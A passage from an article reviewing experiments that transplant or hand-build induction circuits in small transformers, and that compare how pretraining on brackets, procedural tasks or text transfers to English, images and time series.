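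The network with four induction heads and no previous-token heads did no better than one with random heads. This is expected, because an induction head has nothing to match without a previous-token head's output. Previous-token heads without induction heads reached 64%, possibly because a network that starts with half the circuit quickly learns the other half. But knowing the previous token also helps with other predictions, such as which word follows a common pair, so part of the 64% may not come from copying repeats. Perplexity was the only measure of performance. Splitting it between tokens that complete an earlier pattern and tokens that don't would show how much of the gain comes from copying.

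The circuit is nearly enough to produce the gain, but the erasures are weaker evidence that the gain depends on these particular heads. Erasing the whole circuit left only 6% of the gain, but erasing the first layer alone left 30%, and a new random first layer could disrupt the later layers, which had learned to work with the old one. Erasing only the six circuit heads left 59%. Either the rest of the donor helps the network relearn those heads, or it helps in some other way.

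#### Why the heads need the first layer

A previous-token head must attend to the same relative position whatever the tokens are, so its query and key should be nearly constant. The feedforward part of the first layer makes this possible by adding nearly the same vector at every position. When the researchers replaced that output with its average, which keeps only the shared vector, the main previous-token head still scored 1.00 on attending to the preceding token. The score fell to 0.03 when they set the output to zero.

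This network represents position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, through an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are otherwise constant, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens:

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per token, and the weights determine its strength $A_p$ and shift $\varphi_p$. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ turns each term into $A_p\cos(\theta_p(\Delta - 1))$, which is largest at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token. The fast-rotating pairs contribute most to singling out that token, because slow ones barely distinguish one token back from two. Without the fast pairs, the donor's main previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

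### Writing the circuit by hand

Transplanted weights might carry more than the ability to copy, such as directions that suit English word classes. Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand to rule this out.

They modified ten parts of a random network. Three heads in the first layer copy the current token into a set of directions reserved for it. The first feedforward part adds the constant vector. Two previous-token heads use the formula above to find the preceding token and copy its identity into a second set of directions. Four induction heads compare the first set with the second and copy the token at the matching position. They took each part's location and a few summary figures from the English donor, whose behaviour they measured on random tokens. Before any training, the hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the repeated-token test.

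After 30 million words of English, median perplexity over three seeds was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 from a random start. The hand-built circuit therefore gave

$$\frac{88.4 - 70.5}{88.4 - 70.9} = \frac{17.9}{17.5} \approx 1.02$$

times the donor's gain, or 102%. The extra 2% is only 0.4 points of perplexity, less than the variation between seeds, so the two are practically equal. Both are far from the random start, whose best run reached 86.0, while the worst hand-built run reached 71.3.

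The result shows that hidden language knowledge is not a necessary cause. The reserved directions are arbitrary, the embeddings are new, and the measured figures, such as how strongly a head responds to a match, cannot encode a vocabulary or a grammar. A lot of what the donor learned about English may still have survived the reset, but if so, it made no measurable difference at this training length.

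The experiments don't control for the possibility that the constant vector and the copies of each token might make a network easier to train even without a working circuit. A deliberately broken version, with heads that look two tokens back instead of one, would test this. In the transplants, induction heads failed without previous-token heads, which suggests that the broken version would do much worse. It is also unclear why the hand-built circuit did better than the transplanted one, which recovered 79%. The transplanted heads may have adapted to parts of the donor that the researchers did not transplant.

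Experiments with modified architectures also suggest that copying matters for language. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) changed attention so that networks learn induction heads faster, and the new design often modelled language better than the standard one. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), networks with a built-in way to copy from their input formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary networks (counted on sequences of 128 tokens), apparently because the built-in mechanism did the copying instead.

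### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit can't explain the smaller gain from brackets. The bracket donor had no induction heads, and the network started from it formed them no earlier than the random-start network did. Its lead over the random-start network peaked at about 15% after 4 or 5 million words, before either network had induction heads. The lead then settled at about 5% and lasted to the end of the 100-million-word run.

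After 300 million words of English, perplexity was 32.2 with the best bracket donor, 32.9 with the English donor of the same size and 33.2 from a random start. The English donor's remaining lead over the random start is within the noise. The best bracket donor, trained on 100 million words of brackets, kept its lead in every seed. The four smaller bracket donors ended between 33.0 and 33.5, no better on average than a random start, so the evidence for a lasting benefit from brackets needs replication before it can support strong conclusions.

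Hu and colleagues had already found signs that bracket-trained heads stay in use. After bracket training, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English, and afterwards disabled the other half. The network did much better than when they disabled random halves, though worse than with all its heads. They interpret the remaining heads as a subnetwork for hierarchical structure. But the test doesn't show what the heads compute, and they might also have become important in both phases because they started at a favourable scale. A statistics-only start would help tell these possibilities apart.

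A short first phase on natural language can also do harm. Compared with random weights, donors trained on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of English, and by 6% to 13% after 100 million. Fittschen and colleagues leave the cause open. With their batch size, a million words is only about 85 weight updates. The result contradicts the idea that almost any training makes later training easier, as it seemed to in the robot experiments.

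The learning rate may be part of the reason. The researchers chose the best-performing rate for each source and length. For 1 million words of English it was 0.002, four times the rate for 100 million words. For 1 million part-of-speech tags it was 0.0003, and that donor never raised perplexity by more than 6% at these lengths. Training the short English donors at the lower rate would show whether the harm comes from the text or from large early updates.

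The analysis covers one donor in one small architecture, and its transplants and hand-built circuit cover only one length of English training. The circuit matches on a single token and copies a single token, so it doesn't explain looser kinds of pattern completion.

### Moving whole types of layer

Experiments that transfer all the attention layers or all the feedforward layers locate the benefit less precisely. Shinnick and colleagues trained two-layer networks on simple procedures, then on the retrieval task mentioned earlier, which requires finding one item among 30 labelled pairs. Each input ends by repeating one label, so the task calls for the kind of lookup an induction circuit performs. The table gives mean accuracy over ten seeds, in percent. Networks that started from random weights scored 11.3.

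| First phase | Whole network | Attention only | Feedforward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Tracking a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Attention layers trained to copy were nearly perfect at retrieval by themselves, which suggests that they contained something like an induction circuit, though the researchers didn't look for one. With nested brackets, neither type of layer helped alone, but the whole network scored 98.3%. Similarly, in the transplants by Fittschen and colleagues, heads were of little use without the first layer.

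The embeddings, like the task-specific feedforward layers mentioned earlier, may help explain why transferring the whole network often failed. When the two tasks had different vocabularies, whole-network transfer started every token with the same embedding, the average of the pretrained ones, while attention-only transfer started with random embeddings. Giving both versions random embeddings would show whether the embeddings contributed to the failures.

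They also combined attention layers trained on removing duplicates with feedforward layers trained on a cellular automaton. The combined network scored 94% on retrieval, 80% on addition, 83% on addition with reversed digits and 99% on sorting, compared with 11%, 59%, 76% and 83% from a random start. The gain on reversed addition is well within the variation between seeds, but the other gains suggest that some learned parts work outside the network they were trained in.

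For ordinary text, the feedforward layers seemed to matter more than the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found that after a procedural first phase, transferring only the feedforward layers worked best for English, while transferring only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments. On a large web corpus, a network with only its feedforward layers transferred matched the loss of a randomly initialized one using 42% of the text, compared with 55% when they transferred everything.

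This seems to conflict with a head start carried by attention heads, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. The induction circuit also depends on a feedforward part in the first layer. Jiang and colleagues used different sources and compared networks after about 655 million tokens of web text. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, a random-start network had formed its own induction heads long before that point, so any head start from transferred heads would have mostly disappeared. The remaining benefit could come from a different, slower advantage in the feedforward layers, which nobody has identified.

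### Transplants into tasks without language

No published experiment seems to have moved an identified circuit from a text-trained network into a randomly initialized one and then trained that network on images, robot recordings or time series. Three experiments have each done part of this.

In the most precise experiment, Jiang and colleagues moved individual attention heads between tasks. They pretrained small networks on procedural data, trained them on an algorithmic task such as retrieval, and then ranked each network's eight heads by how narrowly they focused their attention. They put the pretrained versions of the three most focused heads into a randomly initialized network and trained it on the same task. It did as well as a network with all the pretrained attention layers, and sometimes better. The three least focused heads gave no benefit. This is good evidence that a few heads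 can carry a transferable computation, but the pretraining data came from artificial procedures, not text, and the researchers chose the heads after seeing how they behaved on the target task.

In a second experiment, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, trained image transformers to fill in missing brackets and then to classify photographs. Pretraining on nested brackets raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.5% to 72.0%. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer reduced it to 69.5%, so about 29% of the gain remained without the learned arrangement of the weights. Shuffling only the attention weights or only the feedforward weights left around 60% of the gain, so neither type of layer accounted for all of it.

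The useful part of these networks was probably not an induction circuit. Training first on sequences that repeat exactly, the most obvious way to teach copying, lowered accuracy to 66.4%. Most of the benefit from brackets was in the last four of the 12 layers, whereas the circuit in the language experiments starts in the first layer. Transferring only the last four layers gave 71.7% accuracy, against 68.9% for only the first four.

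Hand-written structure also helped with images. An existing method sets the starting attention weights to imitate a diagonal pattern common in trained networks. Without any pretraining, it reached 70.7%, which captured nearly two thirds of the gain from pretraining on brackets. On CIFAR-10 it about matched brackets, with 92.9% against 92.8%. A simple pattern that suits many tasks can evidently produce much of the gain that looks like transfer from a particular source.

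Only Takagi used weights trained on text. In those single-layer transplants, described earlier, the input was too short for an induction circuit to work. A layer of GPT-2 contains 12 attention heads and a feedforward part, and Takagi didn't test them separately. The differences between layers were much smaller on the other robots than on Hopper.

The hand-built circuit would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could write it into a random network, train the network to forecast time series, and compare it with a text-pretrained network and an ordinary random one. If the circuit provided much of the head start that text pretraining gives on series with repeating cycles, but little of it on series without them, that would be strong evidence that text and time series share a computation. But the circuit matches exact repeats, and a temperature of 14.2 degrees in one cycle may be 14.3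 in the next. The circuit could continue such a cycle only if the new input layer gave nearby readings similar vectors, or if training taught the circuit to accept approximate matches.
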